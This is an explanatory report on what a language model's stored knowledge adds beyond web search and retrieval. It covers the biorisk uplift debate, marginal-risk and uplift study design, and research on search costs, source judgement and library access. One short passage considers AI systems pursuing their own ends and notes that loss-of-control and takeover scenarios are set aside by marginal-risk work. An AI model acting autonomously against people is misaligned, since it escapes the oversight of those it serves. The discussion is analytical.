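# What a Language Model's Stored Knowledge Adds to Web Search and Retrieval

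## The question and the comparisons that could answer it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. After its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, it can state facts about contract law, virology, medieval history and thousands of other subjects without looking anything up. No person remembers so much from so many fields, but a person with a web browser has little need to, and neither does a model that can run searches. How useful the remembered facts are therefore depends on what else the person or model already has. Since 2023, researchers and AI companies have argued about how much these facts add, mostly over whether models make biological weapons easier to build.

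### How a model comes to hold knowledge

Training starts with a program whose adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, have random values. *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), which LeCun gave to US senators as Meta's chief AI scientist, describes training in lay terms as learning to fill in the blanks. Given a stretch of text, the program assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Training then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the token the writer actually used more probable. Formally, training lowers the sum of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole body of text.

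A language model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. If it hasn't learned how to complete "The capital of Burkina Faso is", it must spread its probability over many city names, and it is penalised whenever the next word is "Ouagadougou". Giving the right name a higher probability reduces the penalty, so training adjusts the weights to do that. The weights can therefore hold the fact without a copy of any page it appeared on. The training text is also very broad, running from financial models to fan fiction, so models "learn something about almost everything", according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). However, the weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so they hold nothing about later events, and training has few occasions to adjust them for a long-tail fact (one that appears in very few documents).

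Stored knowledge is what a model can state or use from its weights alone. A closed-book answer uses only this knowledge, while an open-book answer comes from a model with access to search or documents. In retrieval, the simplest open-book arrangement, software fetches passages from an outside collection and gives them to the model before it answers. A search agent is a model that writes its own queries, reads the results, and repeats until it can answer. Companies sell such agents as "deep research" products. Even a search agent relies on its weights to choose queries, judge a page's quality, and understand its technical vocabulary. Models therefore still use stored knowledge when search is on, which causes much of the difficulty in measuring either one.

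### The dispute of 2023

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In July 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that some steps in using biology to cause harm require knowledge that "cannot be found on Google or in textbooks" (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023). Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether models could supply such steps. Amodei reported that they could supply some, though "incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated that within two to three years models might fill in all the missing pieces unless developers added safeguards. The public could check very little of this, because he described the findings only in broad terms and offered senators the rest in private.

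If the knowledge is not on Google, the model may have got it from training documents that no search engine shows, or pieced it together from documents that any searcher could open. The testimony doesn't distinguish between these. LeCun told another Senate committee that September that language models train on "publicly available data", as Tech Policy Press' *Senate Hearing Addressing the National Security Implications of AI* records. He was making a point about privacy, in answer to a question about accountability and surveillance, but a sceptic could use the remark to argue that whatever the weights hold, somebody once put it where others could read it. That premise is weaker than it sounds, because a public document can still be somewhere no novice would find it, or be useless without four others that use different words for the same thing.

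LeCun made the sceptical case in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said a growing number of studies suggest that a model doesn't help anyone build such a weapon "if you already have access to a search engine" and a library. He also argued that instructions are the easy part, since fifty experienced engineers with a precise recipe for a rocket engine would still blow up a dozen before one worked. The first argument is about stored knowledge and would fail if models turned out to hold things that searchers miss, but the second is about practical skill and would stand even if a model held every relevant fact.

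Others took similar positions. Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* judged the evidence of added risk insufficient, especially compared with a traditional search engine. *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* granted that generative AI would make such work more efficient, as would a search engine or a word processor. It asked whether AI would make the work *much* easier, which is a better question than whether models help at all, because almost any office tool helps a little.

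The early demonstrations could not show what a language model adds to web search. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for one hour. Soice and colleagues concluded from the answers that models would open dangerous biology to people with little or no laboratory training. The exercise had no control group. A second group of students, given the same task and the same hour but a search engine instead of chatbots, would have helped show what the chatbots contributed.

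### Marginal risk and marginal value

A large group of academics and open-source developers turned this complaint into a method. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, were writing about models whose weights anyone can download. They asked how much risk such models add beyond closed models or existing technology, web search included, and named the quantity marginal risk. An analyst following their framework works through six steps:

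1. Identify the threat, including who would act and with what resources.
2. Establish the risk that already exists without the models.
3. Establish the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of the risk the models add.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six of them incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study may still be correct, but it cannot show an increase in risk by itself. They rated the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, where attackers had long had good tools. They rated it considerable for sexual imagery of real people made without their consent, because the new models let non-experts do work that had previously taken skill with tools such as Photoshop.

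Calls for a baseline have continued, and both sides of the original argument came to agree that models should be compared with one, though they disagreed about what the comparison would show. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the developer Cohere objecting that biorisk research still does not systematically compare models with the internet. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) weighs the benefits of openness against its marginal risks at every stage of a model's life. Anthropic, on the other side of the argument, wrote in 2025 that a model's usefulness must be measured against the most accessible alternative, the internet, and it has run trials with a control group that had the web but no language model.

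The same subtraction works for harmless tasks. The marginal value of a model to someone who already has the web is

marginal value = score(person + web + model) − score(person + web)

where the score can be questions answered correctly, plans that experts rate as sound, or anything else that two groups can attempt under equal conditions. People who run such experiments call the result uplift. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, define a human uplift study as one that measures how access to a model changes human performance relative to a counterfactual, usually by assigning people to groups at random. They concede that the name is a misnomer, since some of these studies find no improvement. The 16 practitioners they interviewed also worried about the second term in the subtraction. AI tools have spread into everyday work, which makes it hard to keep a control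 group clean: a participant whose search engine returns a summary written by a model has received part of the treatment.

### Why this subtraction does not isolate stored knowledge

Suppose people with the web score 50 out of 100 on a set of hard questions, and people with the web and a language model score 72. (These scores and all that follow are invented.) The model's marginal value is 22 points, and the question is how much of that comes from facts stored in its weights.

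The subtraction doesn't show what the model contributed. The model may have stated facts that the participants would never have found. It may equally have explained a page they had found but couldn't follow, spotted an arithmetic slip, or run the searches itself and read the results faster than they could. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) listed scientific information, access to online resources and instruction in research among the things language models offer. Part of Anthropic's argument for taking models seriously is that a website cannot give real-time help when someone gets stuck. A model that remembered few facts but explained things patiently and had a good search engine could provide much of that help.

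The opposite error is also possible. A study could measure a marginal value of zero even though the weights hold the missing facts, because participants asked the wrong questions or disbelieved the right answers.

Isolating the effect of stored knowledge requires a different experiment, which compares two models that reason equally well but differ in how many facts they store. Each model is tested with and without search.

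| Invented scores out of 100 | Search off | Search on | Gain from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large store | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Small store | 30 | 74 | 44 |
| Gain from the larger store | 30 | 6 | |

In this invented example, the larger store of knowledge adds 30 points with search off and 6 with search on. Search has replaced four fifths of the extra knowledge's benefit, so LeCun is mostly right in this case.

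If the column with search on instead showed 85 for the large store and 45 for the small one, and nothing else changed, the larger store would add 40 points with search, compared with 30 without it. This could happen if searching well depends on already knowing a good deal, since someone who has never heard of a technique won't search for it by name. The larger store's gain with search on minus its gain with search off is negative if stored knowledge and search substitute for each other and positive if they reinforce each other. The difference is −24 in the table and +10 in this variant.

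Studies often report ratios instead of differences, and two kinds are easy to confuse. The risk ratio divides one success rate by the other, so the column with search off gives 60/30 = 2. The odds ratio divides one odds of success by the other, which gives (60/40) ÷ (30/70) = 3.5. The two ratios are close when success is rare. For example, rates of 2% and 1% give a risk ratio of 2 and an odds ratio of about 2.02. They can differ widely when success is common, and a reader who takes an odds ratio of 3.5 to mean "three and a half times as likely" will greatly overestimate the effect.

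The four-cell design is hard to carry out. Training that adds facts tends to add skill as well, so a researcher has to check separately that the two models reason equally well, for instance on problems that supply every fact they need. The small store can't be empty, because a model with no knowledge could not read the pages it finds, so the design measures what *more* stored knowledge adds. The questions can't be too easy, because both models will then score near 100 with search on, hiding any benefit of the larger store. The result also depends on how long the models can search. The model with the small store might make up nearly all the difference in an hour but very little of it in two minutes.

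### Helping a person, replacing one, and acting against people

So far, this report has treated the model as an aid or as a test subject. "What a model adds" can mean any of three comparisons, and these can give different answers for the same model.

When a model helps a person, the relevant quantity is the marginal value described above. The person decides what to ask and what to believe, and then has to act on it, so the model's stored knowledge contributes only to the extent that the person's questions draw on it.

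When a model replaces a person, the comparison becomes score(model + web) − score(person + web). This comparison matters to an employer choosing between a paralegal and a search agent. In the invented numbers, the model with the large store scores 80 alone, while people using a model score 72. This is possible because a person can make the result worse than it would be if the model worked alone.

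The remaining case is an AI system that pursues its own ends, compared with people who use the web to pursue theirs. Amodei noted in 2023 that most AI systems were still passive and only conversed with users, and he considered control of more autonomous systems a longer-term problem. Work on marginal risk mostly leaves this case out. Kapoor and colleagues explicitly set aside takeover scenarios, and Tse and colleagues exclude loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse.

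Yet this is the comparison in which breadth of knowledge could matter most. Anthropic says that models can develop a breadth across subdisciplines that human experts struggle to match. When a model helps a novice, much of that breadth goes unused, because the novice doesn't know which distant field to ask about. A system acting for itself chooses its own questions, so it can apply a fact from metallurgy to a problem in finance without anyone first suspecting that metallurgy is relevant. But people divide the fields among themselves, and a hundred specialists with web access also cover a lot of ground, though they lose time explaining things to one another.

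Showing that an AI system outperforms people with the web would not be enough to credit its stored knowledge, because it may also be faster or reason better. The lead splits into two parts:

score(AI, large store + web) − score(people + web) = [score(AI, large store + web) − score(AI, small store + web)] + [score(AI, small store + web) − score(people + web)]

Only the first bracket, which is the search-on column of the four-cell table, measures the advantage of breadth. With the invented scores, the system leads people who have only the web by 30 points, of which 6 come from the larger store and 24 from everything else. If the people also have models, they score 72 instead of 50, and the lead falls to 8 points. The larger store still accounts for 6 points, so its share of the lead rises from a fifth to three quarters.

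## Studies of what online research costs people

In his sceptical argument, LeCun compares a language model with a person who has a search engine. How well that person does depends on how long searching takes and how often it leads to wrong answers. Economists had a theory of search costs three decades before the web existed, and researchers in other fields have since measured some of them.

### When to stop looking

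*The Economics of Information* (Stigler, 1961) studied a buyer who wants the lowest price for a good and can learn a seller's price only by asking. In the simplest example, half the sellers charge $2 and half charge $3. A buyer who asks one seller expects to pay $2.50. Asking two lowers the expected price to $2.25, asking three to $2.125, and asking four to about $2.06, so each extra enquiry saves half as much as the one before. The buyer should stop when the next enquiry would cost more than it is likely to save. If an enquiry costs 10 cents, a buyer of one unit should ask three sellers, because the third saves 12.5 cents on average and the fourth only 6.25. A buyer of two units should ask four, because the saving applies to each unit.

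In general, each further enquiry saves less than the one before. If prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected lowest price after n enquiries is 1/(n + 1), and the next enquiry saves a buyer of q units q/[(n + 1)(n + 2)] on average. The second enquiry therefore saves q/6, while the tenth saves q/110.

Stigler's buyer decides in advance how many sellers to ask. Lippman (2016) calls this fixed sample search in *Search and the development of the economics of information*. In the later version that McMillan and Rothschild describe, the buyer pays a fixed cost k to see one price, then decides whether to pay to see another. With the same evenly spread prices, a buyer whose best offer so far is p can expect to save p²/2 by seeing one more price, and should accept any price at or below √(2k). If each price costs 0.02 to see, the buyer should accept 0.2 or less. People use search engines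 in much the same way, reading a page of results and then deciding whether it is good enough.

A sensible person therefore doesn't look up many of the facts they could find. Stigler compared ignorance to subzero weather, which people can spend enough to make tolerable but would be foolish to try to eliminate. Even when a person could look something up, whether they would depends on the stakes.

Stigler noted that a buyer new to a market doesn't know how much prices vary, and so can't tell how much searching is worthwhile. Similarly, a novice in virology can't tell whether a tenth query might turn up something much better than the first. Stigler also considered a person selling a used car by approaching families at random. Fewer than one family in a hundred wants the car, so the seller must approach more than a hundred, on average, to find one that does. Obscure facts are hard to find for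 the same reason, unless somebody has indexed them.

He deliberately left out the quality of goods, which he thought harder to analyse. That is a large omission for research on the web, where judging whether a medical claim is true takes more work than reading a price.

Pirolli and Card (1999), in *Information foraging*, modelled people looking for information on animals looking for food. Information tends to come in patches, such as a website or a journal, and the forager tries to maximise the rate of gain

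R = G / (time between patches + time within patches)

where G is the total value of what the forager finds. The best moment to leave a patch is when its yield per minute has fallen to the average rate available elsewhere. A second group of models concerns scent, meaning the cues, such as the text of a link, from which people guess what a page is worth before opening it. A link labelled with a technical term gives little scent to someone who has never met the term.

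The third group deals with diet, or which items are worth pursuing at all. Suppose a researcher finds ten useful facts an hour by reading abstracts. A textbook that holds 60 useful facts but takes 12 hours to read yields only five an hour, so a rational researcher will never read it, even though its facts are public. A language model's developer processes the textbook once, during training, and every user can then draw on whatever the weights retained. Stigler had noticed the same economy of scale in trade journals and brokers, since the cost of collecting information hardly depends on how many people use it.

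### Which costs a search engine removes

Looking something up involves up to six steps, and a better search engine helps with them very unequally.

1. **Knowing that there is something to ask.** Someone who has never heard that grapefruit interferes with some medicines won't check before breakfast. An engine mostly waits for a query.
2. **Knowing the words experts use.** Engines match synonyms and everyday phrasing, which removes part of this cost.
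3. **Finding pages that hold the answer.** If the page is public and indexed, an engine removes nearly all of this cost. Most of the time that people save over using a library comes from here.
4. **Judging the pages.** Ranking pushes down some of the rubbish, but the reader still has to decide what to believe.
5. **Reconciling pages that disagree.** An engine can put both on one screen. It leaves the reader to work out why they differ.
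6. **Combining pages into a conclusion that none of them contains.** An engine that returns existing documents leaves all of this to the reader.

The model-written summaries that many engines now print take over part of the last three steps, but they count as help from a model.

The remaining steps limit how much a faster engine can help. If a piece of research takes ten hours, four of them spent finding pages, then an engine that found every page instantly would save four hours. No further improvement in finding could touch the other six. (These figures are invented, and the split varies a great deal from task to task.)

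### Searching in somebody else's words

People who want to check a news story need search terms, and the easiest ones to find are in the story itself. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested how searching online affects people's judgments of whether news is true. They ran five experiments with Americans recruited online, sending them popular articles, usually within two or three days of publication, and asking whether each was true. The researchers used the most common verdict among professional fact-checkers as the right answer. In two experiments, one group searched before judging and another did not. In the other three, the same people judged an article without searching, then judged it again after being asked to search.

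| Experiment | Comparison | Change in belief in false articles | Change in belief in true articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Same people, before and after | +7.1 | +2.1* |
| 3 | As 2, with the articles three to six months old | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | As 2, with articles about Covid-19 | +6.7 | +3.0* |
| 5 | Separate groups, with search required | +10.7 | +15.0 |

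The changes are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks those that could easily be due to chance. The 5.7-point rise in the first experiment is a 19% increase in the probability of believing a false article. In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false called it true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed an article then called it false.

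Searching also raised belief in true articles, so these results don't establish that it makes people worse at telling true from false. Belief in true articles rose more than belief in false ones in the experiments with separate groups, but less in the before-and-after experiments. The safest reading is that searching made people believe more of what they had been given to read. Aslett and colleagues point out that most news people see online is true, so a general rise in belief may do them less harm than the results for false articles alone suggest. *Online search is more likely to lead youth to validate true news* (2023) similarly reports that, among young people who judged six news items, searching was better at confirming true stories than at refuting false ones.

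Aslett and colleagues favour data voids as the explanation for why search can support a false story. These are topics or phrases for which a search engine has little to return except unreliable pages. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what Google showed each participant. Queries that copied the false article's headline or web address returned at least one unreliable news site 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other queries. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine", a phrase that reputable outlets don't use. Of the queries that included this phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" before it.

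Participants were more likely to believe false articles if their search results included a fair share of unreliable sites. Those who saw only highly rated sites were no more likely to believe them than people who hadn't searched. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because participants chose their own queries, and people who paste in a headline may differ in other ways from people who don't.

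In *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025), Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues examined 765 queries that participants in the fifth experiment had made about misleading articles. People who reached the right answer had made more queries (an average of 1.82, compared with 1.53) and used fewer words from the headline. Elsweiler and colleagues concluded that how people search matters more than whether they search.

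The researchers then tried to teach the better habits. They gave 200 people one misleading article each and a search page, which for some had a tip at the top. None of the four tips significantly improved the reliability of the sites that people's queries returned. Of those advised to use their own words, 55% identified the article as misleading, compared with 60% of those who got no tip. Advice to read all the results before writing a query looked more promising, at 78%, but the researchers had not planned a statistical test of that outcome and rightly did not run one.

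Participants in every group averaged fewer than 1.5 queries. By Stigler's rule this may have been sensible, since a volunteer in an online study loses nothing by being wrong about an article. Somebody deciding whether to have an operation would presumably search longer. The experiments therefore measure casual checking and probably overstate how badly a motivated person would do.

### Judging a page by leaving it

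Even able and motivated people differ greatly in how well they judge sources. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites while thinking aloud. Participants could search the web as they normally would.

In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two American medical bodies with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians is a splinter group of perhaps 200 to 500, founded in protest at the Academy's support for adoption by gay couples. In another task, participants assessed minimumwage.com, which describes itself as a project of a nonpartisan research institute. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels is behind both the site and the institute. In the last task,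 participants had to find out who had paid the legal bills of nine schoolchildren who sued California over teacher tenure.

| Measure | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment of the College's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Assessment of the wage site (out of 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Average time to find the institute behind the wage site | 51 s | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
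| Share who found the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Answer on the lawsuit's backer (out of 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Average time to name the backer | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

The historians and students mostly read vertically, staying on the page and looking for signs of quality such as references, a sober layout or an address ending in .org. The College's site had all of these, and 60% of the students picked it as the more reliable of the two. The fact-checkers read laterally, leaving an unfamiliar site almost at once and opening new tabs to find out what others said about it. One spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for the organisation's name, and within two minutes had worked out what it stood for.

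The fact-checkers were slowest on the lawsuit. They scanned the list of results before clicking, skipped partisan sites, and confirmed the name in a second source. The students found the name sooner but often took it from a campaigning site without comment.

Some of the historians failed because of how they worded their searches. One typed the wage site's name with a space in the middle, got a full page of results from the organisation she was investigating, and gave up. Another went to the primary source, as he had been trained to do, and spent nearly three minutes in a court document that never mentioned the backer. Both were expert readers but lacked the particular skill the task required.

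The fact-checkers also already knew where various outlets stood politically, that nonprofit status proves little, and that a site can buy or engineer its way to the top of search results. Wineburg and McGrew say that lateral reading requires such knowledge. Results for "person plus web" therefore reflect the person's prior knowledge as well as the web.

The groups were small and not randomly assigned. The fact-checkers did this kind of work professionally, and two of the ten historians used much the same methods. Wineburg and McGrew acknowledge that a sample two or three times the size might have given different results, and that everyone would have done better with an hour per task. Participants also earned credit on the first two tasks for finding out who was behind a site, which is useful evidence about whether an article is accurate, but not proof.

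Teaching the method helps to some extent, as it should if the method accounts for much of the difference. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* describes a trial across an urban school district in which researchers assigned whole classes at random. Students who learned the method became significantly better at judging credibility. McGrew (2023) reviewed such programmes and found evidence of improvement at ages from elementary school to adulthood. In *Judging a text by its author*, Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025) gathered 64 controlled experiments on four ways of teaching people to assess sources, including lateral reading.

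*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, published in 2026, reports less encouraging results. In a trial of 2,666 adults, representative of the German population, some learned to check an outlet laterally and others to search for evidence about a specific claim. Both methods slightly improved people's ability to tell good information from bad, though some of the improvements were too small to distinguish from zero. Two weeks later every group had improved, so the later gains can't simply be attributed to either method. Classroom courses seem to achieve more than short online lessons, but judging pages still takes time and effort after people have been taught how.

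### What it costs to read everything

When studies disagree, a searcher who stops at the first good one may get the wrong answer. Medicine addresses this with systematic reviews, in which reviewers fix a question in advance, search several databases, screen every record against written criteria, and extract and combine the results. This makes systematic reviews a rare case in which someone has measured how much work it takes to reconcile and combine sources.

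*Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews of medical interventions* (Borah, Brown and colleagues, 2017) examined 195 reviews from a public registry. The average review had five authors and took 67 weeks to complete and publish. About 3% of the records that the searches returned ended up in the review. The databases made records easy to find, but reviewers still had to look at each one to decide whether to keep it.

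The 67 weeks include time spent waiting for journals. In *The significant cost of systematic reviews and meta-analyses*, Michelson and Reuter (2019) estimated only the work, at 1.72 years of one scientist's time, or about $141,000. Clark, Glasziou and colleagues (2020) reported a much faster review in *A full systematic review was completed in 2 weeks using automation tools*. Their team was experienced and the question was narrow, so two weeks is closer to the fastest possible time than to the usual one.

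Few questions need a review this thorough. Reviewers go on searching long after Stigler's buyer would have stopped, because one missing trial could bias the result and doctors may rely on it for years. The figures are best read as what it takes to cover a single question almost completely. Most people asking the same question will spend far less and accept a worse answer, unless a review already exists and they can find the better answer with one query.

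### Conclusions that nobody has drawn

Systematic reviews start from a question someone has asked, but Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, was interested in answers that no one had thought to look for. In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), he argued that knowledge can be public yet undiscovered if the facts that imply it are published in separate bodies of writing whose readers don't overlap.

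Swanson's best-known example concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or stress shuts off the blood supply to the fingers and toes. In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), he compared two sets of medical articles. One set reported that patients with Raynaud's tend to have unusually viscous blood, platelets that clump together easily, and blood vessels that constrict too readily. The other reported that fish oil in the diet counteracts all three. Together they suggest that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, but nobody had published that suggestion, and the two groups of researchers rarely cited each other.

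The argument has the form "A affects B, and B affects C, so perhaps A affects C". Swanson also described other forms. People may believe a general claim because they haven't seen a published counterexample that refutes it, and several weak tests of one hypothesis, scattered across journals, may be convincing when combined.

A better search engine doesn't solve this problem, because before 1986 no page linked fish oil to Raynaud's. A searcher could have reached the idea through blood viscosity, but only after deciding to follow up on viscosity. The number of possible connections also grows much faster than the literature. A thousand specialities make 499,500 pairs, and ten thousand make about 50 million. Nearly all the pairs yield nothing useful, and there are too many for anyone to check one at a time.

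This is the strongest reason to expect breadth of memory to add something to search. A reader who already knows both literatures may notice the link without looking for it, while a reader who knows only one has no reason to open the other. But Swanson's case is also a reason not to overstate the benefit, because he worked alone from published articles, with no medical training and no language model. Even a reader who knows both literatures may miss the link.

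Swanson's conclusion was still a hypothesis that needed testing, because many treatments with a plausible mechanism fail in patients. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah published a trial in 1989. Fish oil delayed the onset of attacks in patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, but it did not help those whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease.

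## What search engines, Wikipedia and libraries did for individual capability

Swanson worked from published articles, so anyone with access to them might have connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome. Libraries, search engines and Wikipedia have each given people access to published knowledge they previously lacked, and researchers have measured what some of those people did with it. Their results give a rough idea of how much difference access alone makes.

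### Looking up answers

Chen, Jeon and Kim (2014), in *A day without a search engine*, compared people answering the same questions on the web and in a library. They began with a random sample of queries that Americans had typed into a major search engine on one day in 2009. Trained students removed queries that only a website could satisfy and rewrote the rest as questions. The researchers added a second set from the Internet Public Library, an online service that answers reference questions. Library searchers had no web access but could consult a reference librarian up to twice per session. All searchers earned more for better answers.

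| Measure | Library | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 87–90% | 100% |
| Average time, search-engine questions | 22 min | 7 min |
| Average time, Internet Public Library questions | 19 min | 9 min |
| Factual answers that were correct | 43% | 66% |

The average times cover only questions that people answered in both places. They leave out questions the library users couldn't answer, so the table probably understates how much time the web saved. But people tend to type into a search engine what they expect it to find, which favours the web. The second set of questions partly corrects for this, and the time saved there is 10 minutes rather than 15.

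Even with the web, about a third of the factual answers were wrong. Raters considered the library's sources more trustworthy but less relevant than the web's. Chen and colleagues report that raters judged the library's sources better overall for the Internet Public Library questions.

A diagnosis is harder to look up because a doctor has to turn a patient's history into a query. Tang and Ng (2006), in *Googling for a diagnosis*, took 26 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, chose three to five search terms for each, and searched before reading the published answer. They found the correct diagnosis in 15 cases (58%), counting a case as solved if any of up to three candidate diagnoses was right. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 38% to 77%. The journal had already published the cases, so some web pages may have discussed them.

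The main weakness is that Tang and Ng did not record how many of the cases they could have diagnosed without Google. The 58% is therefore the score of two doctors using the web, and doesn't show how much the web added. One was training in respiratory and sleep medicine and the other was a rheumatologist, and they sometimes recognised the disease before searching. In one case they thought of "hot tub lung", an inflammation caused by a particular bacterium, but marked the search as a failure because only the broader disease was prominent in Google's results.

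Tang and Ng expected patients to do worse with the same search engine, because doctors are better at choosing distinctive search terms and relevant pages. Taubert (2006), in *Use of Google as a diagnostic aid*, replied that the difficulty in a busy clinic was the amount of poor material. He suggested adding the name of a trusted medical reference site to the query, which requires the searcher to already know of one.

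### Libraries and invention

Answering questions is a small part of most work. Economists have counted patents to find out whether access to information also helps people produce something new. Inventors must publish a description of their invention to get a patent, but few people could easily read these descriptions before the internet. Outside the patent office near Washington, only designated patent libraries offered the full documents with tools for searching them. There were 20 of these libraries by 1975. The patent office then expanded the network, and every state had at least one by 1997.

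*Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) compared patenting within 15 miles of 45 new patent libraries with patenting near 267 other libraries, in the same states, that already held government documents. In the five years after a patent library opened, inventors nearby obtained about 3.2 more patents a year per 100,000 people than expected from the comparison, an increase of 18%. With other comparison groups, the increase ranged from 8% to 20%. In the strictest test, which compared each region with regions whose patent libraries opened later, the increase was about 13%.

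The main threat to this result is that libraries applied to join the scheme. A librarian could have applied because they expected local invention to rise, and the library would then appear to have caused the rise. Furman and colleagues cannot rule this out, but patenting in the two groups of regions followed similar trends beforehand. The librarians they interviewed also gave reasons for applying that had little to do with local industry, such as an annual training trip to Washington.

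The libraries seem to have brought existing knowledge to new places, where people used it to make further inventions. More than half of the increase in patents came from patents containing words that inventors elsewhere in the country had used but local inventors had not. Patents with words new to American patenting did not increase. The gains were also largest in chemistry, where a patent typically shows the exact structure of a molecule.

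Furman and colleagues illustrate this with an antibiotic. By 1980 Pfizer had tested more than 2,000 compounds and was close to giving up. Its chemists then found a Yugoslavian company's patent on a molecule with the properties they wanted while reviewing documents at the patent office. They modified the molecule, and Pfizer applied for its own patent six months after the other company's appeared. The drug, Zithromax, became one of the world's best-selling antibiotics. The patent was decisive, but the chemists had years of failed work behind them and recognized its value immediately.

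Public libraries with a more general stock also seem to have encouraged invention. Andrew Carnegie, the steel magnate, paid for more than 1,500 of them in the United States between 1883 and 1919. *Knowledge Access* (Berkes and Nencka, 2020) compared towns that built one with towns that qualified and applied but never built. Patenting rose by 7–11% in the 20 years after construction. According to an earlier version of the study, *'Novel' Ideas* (2019), the comparison towns had preliminary approval and then rejected Carnegie's offer. They were therefore more similar to the recipients than an average town, but they may also have cared less about education or had less money to run a library.

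A new library may also do more than lend books, for example by giving people somewhere to meet or making a town more attractive. Furman and colleagues cite a study by Andrews, who found that founding a university raised local patenting by 45%, mainly because the population became denser and apparently not because knowledge spread. Patent libraries give stronger evidence about the effect of information itself, since most were existing libraries that only added a collection.

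Zheng and Wang (2020), in *Shadow of the Great Firewall*, studied innovation in China after the government blocked Google, and concluded that the block had harmed it. The effect of the block is hard to separate from the effects of other changes in China at around the same time. Inventors could still use domestic search engines, and some could get round the block, so the study bears on the value of a better search engine to people who already have another. This is closer to the question about language models than a comparison with no search engine would be.

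### A randomised test with Wikipedia

Researchers can choose at random which articles to add to an encyclopedia, whereas the locations of patent libraries were chosen deliberately. Thompson and Hanley (2017) did this with chemistry in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*. They commissioned doctoral students to write 43 articles on topics that Wikipedia didn't cover, and in January 2015 they posted a random half, as Zastrow (2017) reported in *Nature*. They kept the other half as a control group.

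Thompson and Hanley posted some Wikipedia articles, held others back, and measured how closely the wording of later journal articles resembled each one. They compared wording because scientists rarely acknowledge using an encyclopedia, so counting citations of Wikipedia would have missed most of its influence. The wording of journal articles shifted more towards the posted articles than towards those held back. An average posted article received tens of thousands of views and changed the wording of hundreds of related papers. The scientific papers it cited also gained citations.

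Random assignment makes it hard to attribute these results to a breakthrough that inspired both the encyclopedia article and the papers. But the experiment measured influence, and a chemist who borrows a phrase or cites a different paper may not have done better chemistry. The experiment was also small and covered one field, so the effect might differ in subjects where researchers rely less on summaries.

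### Who gained

Better access often helps people most when they already know how to use it. In *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*, Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015) studied a public programme in Norway that brought broadband to different municipalities in different years because its funding was limited. They used these differences in timing to estimate broadband's effects on workers. When firms adopted broadband, skilled workers became more productive and earned more. Unskilled workers did worse, because the technology replaced some of their routine tasks. The main weakness of this method is that municipalities that got broadband early may have been changing in other ways. Firms also use broadband for email, orders and software, so only part of the effect can come from looking things up.

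*New study shows the surprising power of Wikipedia in science* (2017), a news report on the first draft of Thompson and Hanley's study, described Wikipedia's effect as stronger in developing countries, where fewer scientists can read expensive journals. In the later version, Thompson and Hanley found the strongest effect in the richest quarter of countries. They suggest that scientists use Wikipedia as a guide to journals they can already open. If so, a free summary would be most useful to people who can also read the journals. The difference between richer and poorer countries reversed on reanalysis, however, so it deserves less confidence than the main result.

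After a patent library opened, lone inventors without an earlier patent obtained 0.4 more patents a year per 100,000 people, about 7% above their average. Those who had patented before obtained 0.7 more, or 17%. These estimates are too imprecise to establish that novices gained less, and among companies, output rose more for those new to patenting (about 23%) than for older ones (about 16%). Neither the Norwegian nor the patent evidence supports the general claim that access turns novices into experts.

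### What easy access does to memory

Search engines may also lead people to remember less, because they can look things up. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011), in *Google Effects on Memory*, asked people to type trivia statements into a computer. Those who expected the computer to save the statements later recalled fewer of them than those who expected it to erase them. In another experiment, people were slower to name the colour of computer-related words after answering hard questions, which the researchers took as a sign that hard questions made people think of computers.

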